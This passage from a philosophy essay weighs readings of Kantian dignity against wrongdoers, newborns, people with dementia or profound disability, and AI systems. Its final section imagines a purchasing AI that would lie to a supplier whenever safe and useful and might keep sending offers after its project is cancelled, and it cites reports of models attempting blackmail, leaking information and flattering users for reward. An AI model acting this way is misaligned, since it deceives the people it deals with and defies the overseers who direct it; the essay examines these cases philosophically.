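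Hay keeps both thoughts by separating being an end in itself from having dignity. People are ends in themselves because of their humanity, which she defines as the bare capacity to set and pursue ends by reason. They have dignity only to the extent that they act morally, so they can have more or less of it. Tralala and the adviser have lost dignity, but others must treat them with the same restraint they owe anyone else, and the two must still respect themselves.

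It sounds odd to say that a person can lose an unconditional worth by behaving badly. Hay replies that moral goodness has unconditional worth, but that nobody possesses moral goodness unconditionally. Similarly, a vaccine may work in everyone who takes it, though not everyone has taken it. The reply is coherent, but it means that dignity does not support Tralala's claim to respect, so Hay has to find support for that claim elsewhere.

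Hay grounds dignity in the fact that our rational capacities make it possible for us to act morally. This gives us no reason to respect a being that can set ends but cannot act morally. Hay also says that anyone with minimally working rational capacities is both the author of the moral law and subject to it. So although she describes humanity as the power to set ends, her account rests on the capacity for morality.

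Hay admits that she denies Kant's claim that rational creatures are ends in themselves only through their personality (5:87). She also denies his claim that humanity itself is a dignity (6:462). She does not know how to make all the passages consistent, and relies on what she takes to be Kant's usual way of speaking. I doubt that it is his usual way. Where he contrasts dignity with the price a person has through the ability to set ends, he treats being an end in itself and having dignity as equivalent: we must value a person "as an end in itself, that is, he possesses a dignity" (6:434–435).

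On Fasoro's view, bad conduct can take away more. His "entitled dignity", unlike Sensen's initial dignity, gives people a claim on others. But he agrees with Dean that only actual obedience to the moral law is an end in itself, so a wrongdoer loses "true dignity", is no longer worthy of respect, and may also forfeit the entitlement.

This makes it hard to see what the entitlement was for. Fasoro calls it an innate right that everyone has, whatever they do. If the adviser can forfeit it by misusing his freedom, then it does depend on what he does. If he cannot, the doctor must respect the adviser even though the adviser isn't worthy of respect, which is much the same as the moral-capacity reading.

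Kumar grounds dignity in the moral law, personhood, giving oneself the law and virtue, rather than in any one of them alone. He argues that the dignity of the law and the dignity in human nature presuppose each other. A person would have nothing to take up and follow without the law, and the law could not give human beings dignity unless there were persons who could grasp it, adopt it and struggle to keep it. By personhood he means a built-in rational purpose, to produce a good will, which nothing else can replace. A vicious person keeps the dignity of personhood but lacks the dignity of lawgiving and of virtue.

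Kumar tests this on a case from Samuel Kerstein, in which a journalist has discovered financial irregularities in a large company and one of its security officers is about to kill him. Kumar thinks the journalist may shoot first, because the officer is acting viciously and so lacks two kinds of dignity, and a quick death need not violate the dignity of personhood that the officer keeps. Kant similarly accepts execution but not having a criminal torn apart by dogs.

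The journalist's permission to defend himself does not seem to depend on the officer's loss of dignity. Suppose the officer is a conscientious man whose employers have convinced him that the journalist is carrying a bomb. He has not acted viciously and so has not lost his dignity, yet many people would say that the journalist may still defend himself. If they are right, the permission comes from the threat and not from the officer's character.

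It is also doubtful that a vicious person lacks the dignity of lawgiving. Kumar counts someone as giving himself the law only if he wills actions that accord with it. But Kant says the dignity of humanity consists in the *capacity* to give universal law (4:440). If the adviser did not give himself the law in any sense, we would also need another explanation of why it bound him.

### Whether Kant divided dignity himself

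Schönecker and Schmidt, Sensen, Hay, Fasoro and Kumar all hold that a virtuous person has some dignity that a wrongdoer lacks. Kant partly supports them. In the *Groundwork* he speaks, within a few pages, both of the dignity of every rational nature and of the dignity of a person who fulfils all his duties. Fasoro cites better evidence from Kant's private notes, where Kant writes that the dignity of human nature lies solely in freedom, but that the dignity of a human being, which he explains as worthiness, rests on the *use* of freedom. This is very nearly the distinction between initial and realised dignity. Fasoro also cites the *Vienna Logic*, a set of notes from Kant's logic lectures, according to which the true dignity of man rests on morality.

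So the idea of two levels was not invented to save Kant from contradiction, though Fasoro admits that Kant never explicitly says there are two kinds of dignity. The theories built on that idea have less support in Kant's text. Hay's claim that one feature makes us ends in themselves and another gives us dignity conflicts with several of Kant's plain statements. Bader's contrast between status and value has a basis in Kant's distinction between an end that already exists and an end to be produced (4:437). But Dean's point about the word *Wert* counts against Bader as well as Glasgow, and Kant never says that dignity isn't a kind of worth. Bader also mentions, in a note, lecture notes in which Kant says that man has dignity only insofar as he is morally good.

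That remark and the one in the *Vienna Logic* would support Dean if they concerned the dignity that gives people claims on one another, but the private note suggests that they don't. Kant says there that a man who uses his freedom well makes himself worthy of everything good. A man who has used his freedom to rob pensioners may not deserve to be happy, but it does not follow that a doctor may secretly sedate him.

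## 1998 to 2026: infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities

The unrepentant adviser keeps his standing because he could have acted on a law that he understood, but some human beings could not have done so. Ida is two days old and healthy. Walter, a retired judge, has such advanced dementia that he can no longer recognize his daughter or follow a whole sentence, and he will not recover. Tomas is thirty, and his brain stopped developing before he was born. He likes music and warm water and cries out when something hurts, but he has never thought about what he ought to do and never will.

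On the good-will reading, none of the three is an end in itself, because none is committed to anything. Walter may have had a good will for fifty years, but he no longer has one. Dean would have to protect them as he protects the adviser, through rules that good people would agree on. The moral-capacity reading is less inclusive than it seems, because all three lack a working ability to act morally and only Ida clearly has the predisposition.

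The argument that protected the adviser works against Ida, Walter and Tomas, who have no duties. Bader holds that the moral law is reciprocal, so anyone who has duties must also be someone to whom others have duties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, a theory that gives moral status only to those who can both make and answer moral claims would also exclude infants and young children.

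The end-setting reading asks for less than the moral-capacity reading, but Wood, who made the fullest case for it, says that small children and people with severe mental impairments lack humanity in Kant's technical sense because they cannot set ends by reason. The reading is more generous only toward people who can set some ends. Fix, in *The Unity of the Moral Domain*, discusses Richard Arneson's example of a being who sets just a few ends in her life, each time choosing among two or three simple options. Arneson denies that she is a person. Fix answers that when she decides to have lunch, Arneson would wrong her by stealing her fries and spitting in her soup. If she could not grasp any moral requirement, the end-setting reading would still protect her, and the moral-capacity reading might not. Neither reading would protect Ida, Walter or Tomas without some further argument.

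Kerstein (2014), in *Kantian dignity*, reads Kant as including both the capacity to set ends and the capacity to act autonomously in rational nature. A being with these capacities has dignity, however poorly developed they are, and a human being without them has none. Few disabled people come close to lacking them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, virtually everyone with Down syndrome or autism has basic moral status on Kant's theory, as does someone who is asleep or in a coma. Kant seems to exclude infants born without most of the brain, people in a persistent vegetative state, and others with the most severe cognitive disabilities. Walter's position is uncertain because, according to the same entry, a capacity can be permanently dormant without being absent.

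Rawls's theory of justice relies on two moral powers that some people lack. But he took it as obvious that we have duties to all human beings, however severe their disabilities, and he wrote that we might have to reject his theory if nobody could extend it to cover them.

### What Kant says about children

Kant discusses only Ida's case directly. In the half of *The Metaphysics of Morals* on law, he asks what parents owe their children. He says that a child is a person, and that we cannot conceive how a physical process could produce a free being. For practical purposes, we must therefore think of procreation as two people bringing a person into the world without that person's consent (6:280–281). The parents owe it to the child to make it content with its condition, as far as they can. They may not destroy it as if they had made it, because nobody can make a free being in that way, and they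 may not abandon it to chance, because they have brought a citizen of the world into existence.

Kant argues that because a child is free, there are limits on what its parents may do. He does not say that the child can reason. Ibáñez and Orozco (2025), in *¿Sólo los humanos racionales poseen dignidad?*, point out that he does not say it will reason later either, though they suspect that he had ordinary children in mind. Ida therefore has full standing at two days old. She apparently had it before she was born, because Kant mentions in his discussion of suicide that a pregnant woman who kills herself may commit a crime against another person as well as against herself (6:422).

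In the *Anthropology*, Kant seems to require more. He says a human being is a person because he can have the thought "I", even before he can say the word (7:127). But he then describes a boy who already talks fairly well and still says "Karl wants to eat". When the boy first says "I", Kant writes, a light seems to dawn on him, and he now thinks himself, where before he only felt himself. Ibáñez and Orozco take this to mean that children are persons in progress. They also see that this reading cannot help someone like Tomas, who will never think of himself as an "I". If being a person required that thought, Ida would not be one yet either. The passage about parents is better evidence of her standing, because there Kant says what other people owe a child.

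Two further passages are less humane. Kant says that a child born outside marriage has slipped into the commonwealth like contraband goods, so the state can ignore both its existence and its destruction (6:336). He is discussing how the law should punish a mother who kills such a child to escape disgrace, not who is a person, but the remark is hard to reconcile with what he had said about citizens of the world. In the *Anthropology*, he says that the most extreme mental deficiency is less a sickness of the soul than a lack of soul (7:212). He is classifying mental disorders and draws no conclusion about what anyone may do to people with this condition. Still, this is as close as he comes to mentioning anyone like Tomas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little or no evidence that Kant ever thought about the moral problem.

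### Kain on Kant's biology

In "Kant's Defense of Human Moral Status" (2009), Patrick Kain argues that Kant's theories of biology and psychology gave him a principled reason for calling every human being a person. Kant thought that all members of a species inherit the same original predispositions, and that circumstances affect which of them develop but cannot add or remove any. For example, he thought birds of one species carry the germ of an extra layer of feathers, which grows only in a cold climate. Since personality is one of the original predispositions that Kant lists in the *Religion*, every human organism has it, whether or not it ever develops.

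Ibáñez and Orozco report that Kain also thinks Kant was serious when he wrote that parents bring a person into the world. Kain conjectures that the phrase expresses a preference for the view that human souls exist before conception, and perhaps that God created all of them together with the world. If this is right, damage to a growing brain does not affect the soul that has the moral predisposition.

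On Kain's account, all three people have full standing. Ida's predisposition has not developed yet, Walter's no longer shows, and Tomas's will never show. Of all the answers, this one is closest to Kant's view. It explains why Kant was so confident that every human being is an end in itself, and why he thought that even the worst criminal could not lose the predisposition to good. The remark about a lack of soul counts against it. Kant's morally dead man is consistent with it, because he is only hypothetical, as Kain's account requires.

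It is less clear that anyone should accept the answer today. A doctor looking for Tomas's predisposition could point to little besides his genes, and some conditions like his have a genetic cause. The appeal to souls avoids this difficulty, but Ibáñez and Orozco object that it relies on a dualism that Kant thought we could never know to be true. It might also give us duties to rational beings without bodies. They think Kant noticed this problem, because he later says we can have duties only to persons whom we meet in experience (6:442).

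Kain could correctly reply that nobody has observed freedom in the adviser either. But we have some reason to ascribe freedom to the adviser, because he understood that he ought not to rob his clients, and Kant thinks that people discover their freedom through such thoughts. Tomas has never had such a thought, so this reason doesn't apply to him.

### Belonging to a moral kind

Fix reaches the same conclusion as Kain without relying on souls or Kant's biology. He distinguishes having a capacity from having developed it. Neither a newborn nor a rock can speak, but if we talk to both for three years, only the newborn will start to answer. Since we did the same to both, the newborn must have had something that the rock lacked. Fix says the same of practical reason, the capacity to act from an understanding of what to do. People develop it to different degrees, but an animal either has it by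 nature or does not. Infants, people with dementia and people with severe cognitive disabilities all have it, so others can wrong them, although they cannot wrong anyone.

Equal standing does not require treating everyone alike. In Fix's example, he may bathe his infant nephew without asking, but not an adult who smells just as bad. He may also leave wild animals out in the rain, but leaving his nephew there would be neglect.

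The comparison with the rock is a good argument about Ida. It also fits Walter fairly well, since he spent decades using the capacity, and Fix describes such a decline as the decay of a capacity the person still has. But it seems to count against Tomas. His parents talked to him for years too, and no upbringing would have made him speak or deliberate. To include him, Fix has to rely on the words "by nature" and say that Tomas has practical reason because he is human, whatever happened to his brain. Lee (2017) makes this assumption openly in *Having a Rational Nature as the Basis for Being a Subject*, though he does not argue from Kant. He bases rights on what kind of substance a being is and argues that radically impaired human beings still belong to the kind whose nature is oriented to thought and choice.

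Ibáñez and Orozco base dignity on the species itself. They start from Kant's essay on universal history, which says that the human predispositions for using reason can develop fully only in the species, not in the individual (8:18). They regard morality as a task for humanity as a whole, because nobody discovers morality or builds a just legal order alone. Kant also says that when reason commands mutual benevolence, its idea of humanity includes the entire species (6:451). They conclude that every member of the one species that is aware of the moral law has dignity. Tomas, Ida and Walter each have a claim to protection but no duties. Ibáñez and Orozco call this view a conceptual reconstruction from Kantian premises and do not claim that Kant held it.

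The essay on history gives it only weak support. Kant argues there that one life is too short to perfect human reason, so each generation must pass on what it has learned. This explains why even a brilliant person falls short of what the species may achieve, but it does not show that someone who takes no part in the task shares the dignity of those who do.

Kahn, who defended Kant's footnote about the merely prudent reasoner, criticizes this kind of answer in *The problem of the Kantian line*. He asks why we should judge Tomas by what is normal for human beings rather than for animals or people with profound intellectual disabilities, groups in which reason is not normal. He also imagines a rational mouse. Reason is not normal for mice, so an argument from the nature of the species seems to deny the mouse dignity.

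A defender can easily answer the point about the mouse by saying that dignity might come either from belonging to a moral species or from being able to reason morally. The question about groups is harder. Suppose a virus damaged nearly every newborn for two centuries, so that most human beings were like Tomas and reason was rare in the species. It would be strange if Tomas lost his dignity because of what had happened to other people, and just as strange if he has it now because other people can reason.

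Ibáñez and Orozco consider a related objection, that nobody can derive a moral conclusion from a biological fact. They reply that the step from "this is a person" to "this deserves respect" has the same form. But Kant defines a person as someone to whom we can impute actions (6:223), which already concerns morality, whereas belonging to *Homo sapiens* does not. Ibáñez and Orozco can say that they mean a *moral* species, though Kant himself never ties dignity to a species. Even so, the species is moral only because some of its members can act morally, and we still need to know why the others should share their status.

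### A person as a whole life

Unlike Tomas, Ida is expected to become a person, and Kahn thinks this gives a Kantian the best available reason to value children. He compares her to a cultured pearl a month before the harvest, which a farmer would not treat like a stone. He thinks a child already has real value because she is as close to being a person as anyone can be without being one. But a pearl farmer looks after an oyster for the sake of the pearl. If Ida's value comes from what she will become, Kahn has difficulty explaining why she should be valued for her own sake now.

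Korsgaard offers a way around this problem in *Fellow Creatures* (2018), where she suggests that moral standing belongs to the subject of a whole life, not to a stage of that life. On this view, Ida at two days old is the same rational individual as Ida at forty, so anyone who neglects the newborn neglects that rational individual. Likewise, Walter is the same individual who served as a judge for thirty years, and humiliating him now means humiliating the judge.

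This seems much better than appealing to potential, because it does not base Ida's standing on somebody who does not exist yet. But it does not help Tomas, whose life contains no reasoning at any stage, and it may not always help newborns. If Ida dies of an unnoticed heart defect on her ninth day, reason will never have been part of her life. Yet someone who left her in the cold on her second day would surely still have wronged her.

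For such cases Korsgaard needs another of her arguments. She says that a creature is something that functions as a whole, not a collection of properties, and that human beings function partly by reasoning. Tomas is then a rational being whose reason cannot work, not a different sort of animal. His standing again depends on the kind of creature he is, but this argument appeals to how human beings are organised rather than how most of them turn out, so the virus example would not undermine it. We would still have to decide whether a body that never formed the parts needed for reasoning is organised for reasoning.

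The whole-life view is meant to repair Kant's position, but Kant doesn't state it himself. In the *Anthropology*, he suggests instead that the unity of consciousness makes a human being one and the same person through every change (7:127), and Walter may have lost much of that unity.

Kahn protects Walter in another way. He first argues that something can go against a person's interests without the person ever noticing. In his example, a man wants his wife to love him and be faithful. She despises him and is having an affair, but he never finds out. His wish remains unfulfilled, however happy he feels. Kahn then applies this to a woman who promises her grandmother, whose mind is still clear, that she will take care of her. She keeps the promise until her grandmother stops recognising her. Then she stays away, just because she can't be bothered, and her grandmother dies of thirst and hunger.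 Kahn thinks the granddaughter disrespects the person her grandmother used to be.

Kahn's argument is convincing and needs only ordinary Kantian ideas about respect, but it bases the duty on what the person wanted earlier. Suppose Walter, while still a judge, told his daughter not to waste money on his comfort once he no longer knew her. He now enjoys his lunch and is frightened when left alone. On Kahn's argument, his earlier wishes give her no reason to visit and may give her a reason not to. On the whole-life view, Walter has a claim now because he is the same person as the judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the authority of an earlier self over a later one as a separate dispute and confines its discussion to disabilities that begin at birth or early in life.

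### Wood's proposal and O'Neill's reply

Wood accepts that none of the three is a person, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among philosophers who admit that people with certain severe disabilities lack the basic status that others have. But in Wood and O'Neill (1998), *Kant on Duties Regarding Nonrational Nature*, he tries to show that a Kantian can still value them for the right reason. The two papers are mainly about animals and the natural world.

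Wood blames what he calls the personification principle, the assumption that we can respect rational nature only by respecting it in someone's person, so that every duty is a duty to some person. He proposes to drop this principle and keep the rest of the theory. In his view, we should also respect rational nature in the abstract, which means respecting beings suitably related to it. They may have it only potentially, or have had it in the past, or have what Wood calls "fragments of it or necessary conditions of it". Ida has rational nature potentially, and Walter had it once. Tomas has fragments of it, if preferring one piece of music to another is a fragment of setting ends. Wood thinks that indifference to the reason developing in a child would show contempt for reason itself.

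Kahn raises three objections. First, dropping the principle does not extend respect to anyone new, because every being with rational nature is already a person. Only the added claim about fragments and conditions extends respect further, and that claim does not follow from respect for rational nature. Second, the added claim covers too much, since it would require respect for oxygen, which is a necessary condition of human reasoning. Kahn admits that Wood can probably answer these first two objections by focusing less on conditions and more on mental capacities such as the ability to suffer.

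Kahn takes his third objection more seriously. If small children are not persons, the moral law does not bind them. If personhood began at eighteen, we would do no wrong by using teenagers for target practice, and they would do no wrong by using us the same way. He thinks Wood avoids only the first of these results. The objection has some force for teenagers, but much less for Wood's own cases. Most people believe that a newborn can do nothing wrong and that we can wrong her terribly, so a theory is not incomplete because it says both.

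A different objection seems more damaging. If I respect Ida because of her relation to rational nature in the abstract, it is not clear that I respect *her*. Someone may refuse to burn a flag out of respect for a country, but burning it would not wrong the flag. Wood can explain why abandoning Ida would be bad, but he also needs to explain why it would wrong her.

According to Kahn, O'Neill agrees with Wood that a Kantian may drop the clause about persons. But her conclusions are more cautious than Wood's. She argues that only humans or other rational beings can have obligations, and that it doesn't follow that they can have them only to one another. Still, she thinks Kant's argument for the unconditional value of rational beings does not easily extend to animals. Kant allows only indirect duties with regard to animals, which protect their welfare but give them no rights. Indirect duties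 can also cover species, habitats and biodiversity.

If we treated Ida in the same way, we would give her less than Kant himself does, since he says that children have an innate right to their parents' care (6:280). So O'Neill's reply shows how little a Kantian can offer a being that is not a person. Wood's answer is a repair of Kant's theory, since it begins by rejecting something Kant believed. The idea of indirect duties comes from Kant, but he applied it to animals and never to human beings.

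### Protection without equal standing

Kahn keeps Kant's criterion for dignity and argues that its consequences are not so terrible. He says that because reason is hard to detect, we should give people the benefit of the doubt. Korsgaard once made a similar suggestion, which Kahn compares to keeping a whole basket of white beads because one of them is a real pearl. He also argues that Kant's warning about cruelty to animals applies to how we treat human beings who resemble persons. Finally, he argues that children learn to take responsibility only if adults begin to treat them as responsible, much as a singer has to practise before she can sing opera.

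Kahn admits that most of these arguments justify only a kind of play-acting, in which we treat someone as a person for the sake of something else. Some also do not apply to Tomas, who will not learn to take responsibility and has no earlier self whose wishes we could respect. Kahn adds that a society makes moral progress by caring for people like Tomas. But Kahn does not think people with profound intellectual disabilities deserve the respect that we owe to fully rational beings.

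This position is consistent, and the moral-capacity reading probably leads to it if "capacity" means an ability that someone has or could acquire by growing up. Ida's standing then differs a little from an adult's, Walter has what remains of his earlier claims, and Tomas has only indirect protection. Giving people the benefit of the doubt matters a good deal in practice, because doctors have often underestimated people who could not speak, but it does not help an infant whose brain never formed.

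### Kittay and McMahan

Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, thinks these arguments are wrong to start by asking what Tomas can do and whether that is enough. She holds that a person's moral worth can also come from relationships, such as being somebody's child, and that no list of his mental powers could reveal this worth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also doubts that we have any reason to suppose that anyone wholly lacks the relevant powers.

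Jeff McMahan, who wrote *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), answers that such people very probably exist. The brain of a fetus or infant develops gradually, and in some people it must have stopped developing before the relevant powers appeared. He thinks only an individual's own psychological capacities can give it the special status of a person, and belonging to the human species makes no difference. On his view, Tomas does not have that status, and we should compare what we owe him with what we owe an animal whose mind is like his.

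McMahan therefore objects to the ways in which Kain, Fix, and Ibáñez and Orozco try to extend a capacity to people who show no sign of it, not to the idea that status depends on a capacity. In medical research, most people accept painful and even lethal experiments on chimpanzees and other primates if the knowledge is important enough, but nobody may do the same to a disabled human being who understands no more than the primate does. Philosophers like McMahan ask what could justify the difference. Kittay thinks no argument should make us give up the conviction that such an experiment on a human being would be terribly wrong. McMahan thinks even firm convictions must survive criticism, especially when they conflict with our other convictions.

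*Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies* (2016) argues that neither view, taken alone, supports the conclusions that Kittay and McMahan draw about infants with severe cognitive disabilities. A Kantian would object to Kittay that relationships explain why Tomas's mother has duties to him that strangers do not have, but an orphan whom nobody loves has the same claim not to be used in experiments. Kittay can reply that even the orphan is someone's child. But every chimpanzee is also someone's child, so she has to explain why the human relationship matters in a way that the chimpanzee's does not.

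She has a strong complaint in return against Kantians who exclude Tomas. They often say that we should look after him out of kindness to his family, which means we owe his care to his mother. If she died and no other relatives were left, that reason would disappear, but Tomas would need care as much as before.

Some Kantians have responded by revising their account of what makes a being an end in itself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two such attempts. Sensen argues that respecting all human beings is part of being a rational agent and does not depend on any feature of the people we respect. This covers Ida, Walter and Tomas equally. But Sensen still has to explain why we must respect persons and not horses, and cannot do so by pointing to a capacity for morality.

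Korsgaard now argues that valuing ourselves as ends commits us to valuing every human being and every other animal as an end too. On this view, Tomas has a claim of his own because things can go well or badly for him, and this claim does not depend on his family or species. But it does not give him the dignity that Kant bases on moral lawgiving, and a healthy cat has the same kind of claim. Kant would have rejected the argument because it includes animals, since he says that we have duties only to human beings (6:442).

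## 2020 to 2026: AI that reasons well but has no moral motivation

Most people are sure that Tomas, who cannot reason, has claims on us, but many doubt that an AI system does, even though it may reason very well.

Suppose a chain of garden centres gives an AI system the task of cutting what the chain pays its suppliers by eight per cent before spring. Over six days, the system reads four hundred contracts and decides to find out which growers are short of cash, but their accounts turn out to be years old, so it drafts offers instead. During this work, a manager asks whether it could tell a fern grower that a rival has offered a lower price, though no rival has. The system correctly replies that the Formula of Humanity forbids this, because the grower could not share the purpose for which the chain would be using her. But it leaves the lie out of its letter only because she might ring the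 rival and break off the talks, and it would have told the lie if doing so had been safe and useful.

This system's only motive is success at its task. The thought that lying is wrong may be a weak motive in a person and lose to stronger ones, but it doesn't motivate the system at all. The system uses information about duty only to predict how people will react. It is the version of the skilled reasoner that lacks any capacity for morality, and it closely resembles the merely prudent being in Kant's footnote in the *Religion*.

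The purchasing system's reasoning is no longer far-fetched. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) describe tests in which Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found serious flaws in all the major operating systems and web browsers. It also wrote working attacks on them, nearly always without human guidance after the first instruction. They add that leading language models can explain the main systems of moral philosophy well enough to pass a graduate examination comfortably. We can't infer from either fact what motivates such a model, so the purchasing system's lack of moral motives is an assumption of the example.

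### Two readings that deny it dignity

Dean's argument is about human beings, so applying the good-will reading to a machine is an inference, though an easy one. The bookkeeper who moved an invoice kept her good will because she had a commitment, even though she fell short of it. The purchasing system has no such commitment, so on this reading it has no good will.

The system has no greed or fear, and so never puts self-love above the moral law, but this does not give it a good will. Kant's holy will also has no contrary desires, but it acts on the moral law, whereas this system acts on the eight per cent. If the moral law is no incentive for the system, then by Kant's own account it is neither good nor evil. It therefore lacks dignity, even though it is not a scoundrel.

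An AI's good behaviour doesn't give it a good will, any more than charging fixed prices gave Kant's shopkeeper one. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) draws on the same Kantian distinction to separate legal agency, which concerns the external conditions under which members of a society interact, from moral agency, which concerns their inner motives.

On the moral-capacity reading, dignity depends only on whether the system *could* act from duty. Allison defines this capacity as the ability to recognise the categorical imperative and obey it. The system's answer to the manager shows that it knows what the imperative forbids, but recognising a command as binding on oneself takes more than that. A historian can say exactly what the rule of a medieval monastery forbade without thinking that she must obey it. The system knows the moral law in roughly this way,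 and no further thought could turn its knowledge into a motive. It therefore lacks the capacity for morality and, on this reading, dignity. Bader had already excluded a being that acts on principles fit for everyone but cannot adopt them because they are fit for everyone.

This verdict depends on the system having no moral motive at all. If it had one but always ignored it, it would keep its dignity, just as the adviser who robbed his elderly clients keeps his.

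In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) distinguish two senses of agency. In the engineering sense, an agent needs enough intelligence, enough ways of changing its surroundings, and stable enough goals. Lawyers and philosophers also require a capacity to take moral responsibility. Alexander and Simon conclude that systems with only the first kind of agency "would not be persons according to the Kantian tradition", or under the many legal systems that reflect it. They also think such systems are more dangerous, because they are less likely to arrive at moral behaviour on their own.

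I think Alexander and Simon's conclusion is right, but their wording is looser than Kant's. They paraphrase him as requiring the capacity and drive to act *in accordance with* the moral law. The purchasing system acts in accordance with that law whenever honesty raises its score, but it cannot act *from* it. The difference affects one of their suggested criteria for recognising an AI as a legal person, a robust inclination to act in accordance with appropriate moral principles. Suppose the chain changed the system's task so that every lie lowered its score by more than any discount could raise it. The system might then meet this criterion while still acting only to raise its score. The adviser, by contrast, would fail the criterion if anyone applied it to human beings. Alexander and Simon can reply that they also ask for autonomy in the moral sense, and that they leave the final list to lawmakers.

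Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reach a similar result from Rawls's later political philosophy, in which full members of society have the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of their own good. Rawls says that merely rational agents lack the capacity for a sense of justice and fail to see that other people's claims have any validity of their own. The purchasing system keeps fair terms only while they are profitable, so it does not yet have a sense of justice.

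Some Kantians would exclude the purchasing system along with every other machine. Benossi and Bernecker (2022), in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, argue that robots could not possibly meet Kant's standards for moral agency. Fedotova (2023), in *The Problem of the Possibility of an Artificial Moral Agent*, argues that an AI acts heteronomously, meaning under a law that is not its own, if something outside it determines its actions. The verdict on the purchasing system doesn't depend on these claims about what any machine could be, because the system is described as having no moral motives.

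### Dissent and copies

Matthias (2020), in *Dignity and Dissent in Humans and Non-humans* (*Science and Engineering Ethics*), asks whether robots could have Kantian dignity. He does not treat being artificial as disqualifying, but he says robots would need moral autonomy comparable to ours. A self-driving car that follows its programmer's rules about whom to spare makes no moral choice of its own.

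Matthias treats dissent as the sign of autonomy. If a car rolls straight down a hill, we can't tell whether the steering works until the driver turns the wheel. Similarly, an agent that always behaves well may be acting on its own judgment, or its makers may have left it no alternative. An agent that refuses an order for reasons of its own shows that it can govern itself. The disagreement also has to be moral. Two soldiers may agree on every fact about an enemy and still disagree about whether to shoot him, and a war robot would have to be able to disagree with its commander in this way.

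The purchasing system often disagrees with its manager, but only about facts, such as the lowest price the fern grower will accept. It might also defy him. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, mentions simulations in which advanced systems with conflicting goals sometimes attempted blackmail or tried to leak private information. If the manager cancelled the project and the system kept sending offers, it would be defying him without any moral objection. Matthias can answer that a refusal counts as dissent only if it is based on the system's own moral values. But then the manager has to know why the system refused before he can call it dissent, and the test was supposed to help him find that out.

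Matthias adds that the agent must actually behave morally. He cites Kant's claim that a liar annihilates his own dignity, and infers that every other wrong probably does the same. Together, his conditions require a machine that can do wrong but never does. Very few human beings would meet this standard, which is stricter than Dean's reading because Dean's allows for lapses.

His last condition is individuality. A factory can replace a mass-produced robot with an identical one, like anything else that has a price, so Matthias thinks the existence of copies might itself be a reason to deny robots dignity. This seems to reverse Kant's reasoning. If someone copied the fern grower, down to her last memory, nobody could rightly buy or sell either woman, and a man who killed one could not excuse himself by pointing to the other. A person has no equivalent because she is an end in herself, however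 many people are exactly like her. If the chain runs forty copies of the purchasing system, it may be hard to say which of them would have a claim, but the copies are not why it lacks dignity.

### Whether it sets ends

On the end-setting reading, whether an AI without moral motivation has dignity depends on whether defenders understand "setting an end" in a weaker or a stronger sense. They developed the reading for human beings, so either answer about AI is an inference.

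In the weaker sense, the system sets ends all week. According to *How to Count AIs*, today's AI agents already "promote goals of their own by making decisions of their own". One example is a version of ChatGPT that learned that agreeable answers earned rewards and then flattered users even when they had dangerous ideas. If setting an end requires only this, the purchasing system has the same dignity as the fern grower, and the chain may not use it merely as a means, even though it bought the system only for that purpose.

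Long, Sebo and colleagues took this route more carefully in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024). They argued that there was a realistic possibility that some AI systems would matter morally by around 2035, because of consciousness or "robust agency". They described three levels of such agency. An intentional agent pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also endorse or reject these attitudes. A rational agent can ask whether they are justified and adopt principles as rules of conduct.

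The purchasing system seems to reach the top level, at least if states that function as beliefs and desires count as beliefs and desires. It can reject its own plan, adopt the rule that it should never tell a lie the other side can check, and revise its letters to follow that rule. Long and colleagues say that on some views, which they trace to Kant, rational agency commands a respect that goes beyond compassion. That fits the end-setting reading. On the moral-capacity reading, someone could be a rational agent in this sense and still have only a price rather than dignity. Alexander and Simon say that, for Kant, reasoning already presupposes a moral capacity. Both works appeal to Kant's respect for reason but use "reason" in different senses, so they point to different verdicts on the purchasing system.

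Someone who defends the end-setting reading but does not want to grant the system dignity can say that it does not truly set ends. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current systems only optimise objectives that people have set for them. They think even a bacterium swimming towards food is more of an agent, because it is pursuing its own survival. On their view, an autonomous agent must be able to generate, change and rank its own goals.

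ChatGPT's flattery does not by itself show that it chose its own goal, even though nobody gave it that objective. Similarly, if a family feeds a dog whenever it whines at the table, the dog learns to whine, though nobody wanted this and the dog did not choose whining as an end.

Formosa and colleagues also compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values on the systems from outside. If we used this comparison to deny AI systems dignity, we would have to deny it to those people too. But a woman raised to believe that she exists to serve her brothers has as much dignity as they do. Dignity must therefore depend on whether an agent can question its values, not on where they came from. Formosa and colleagues do add that current systems cannot revise their values.

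This gives the defender a reasonable test. An employee with the same task might ask herself whether eight per cent is worth driving a nearly bankrupt grower out of business. She may carry on, but her answer could stop her. The purchasing system can write out the same question, but its answer will change what it does only if that answer affects the eight per cent. It chooses subgoals only as means to a fixed end. Korsgaard's view leads to the same verdict, since the system never takes its end to be good in a way that others could accept.

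I think this second verdict fits the example better, but it raises a problem. Arneson's imaginary person, who sets only a few simple ends, such as having lunch, seemed more likely to qualify under the end-setting reading than under its rivals. But she may never have asked whether lunch is worth having. If setting an end requires being able to question it, she may fail the test along with the purchasing system, and if it doesn't, the system may pass. A defender could say that she at least wants lunch for herself, while the system's end belongs to the chain. That difference is real, but she did not choose her appetite any more than the system chose its task.

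### Newborns and systems that someone could train

Ida, the two-day-old, has no moral motives either, and the moral-capacity reading can protect her only through a capacity she has not yet developed. The chain's engineers might be able to train the purchasing system to be honest for honesty's sake. If an undeveloped capacity is enough for Ida, it may seem enough for the system too.

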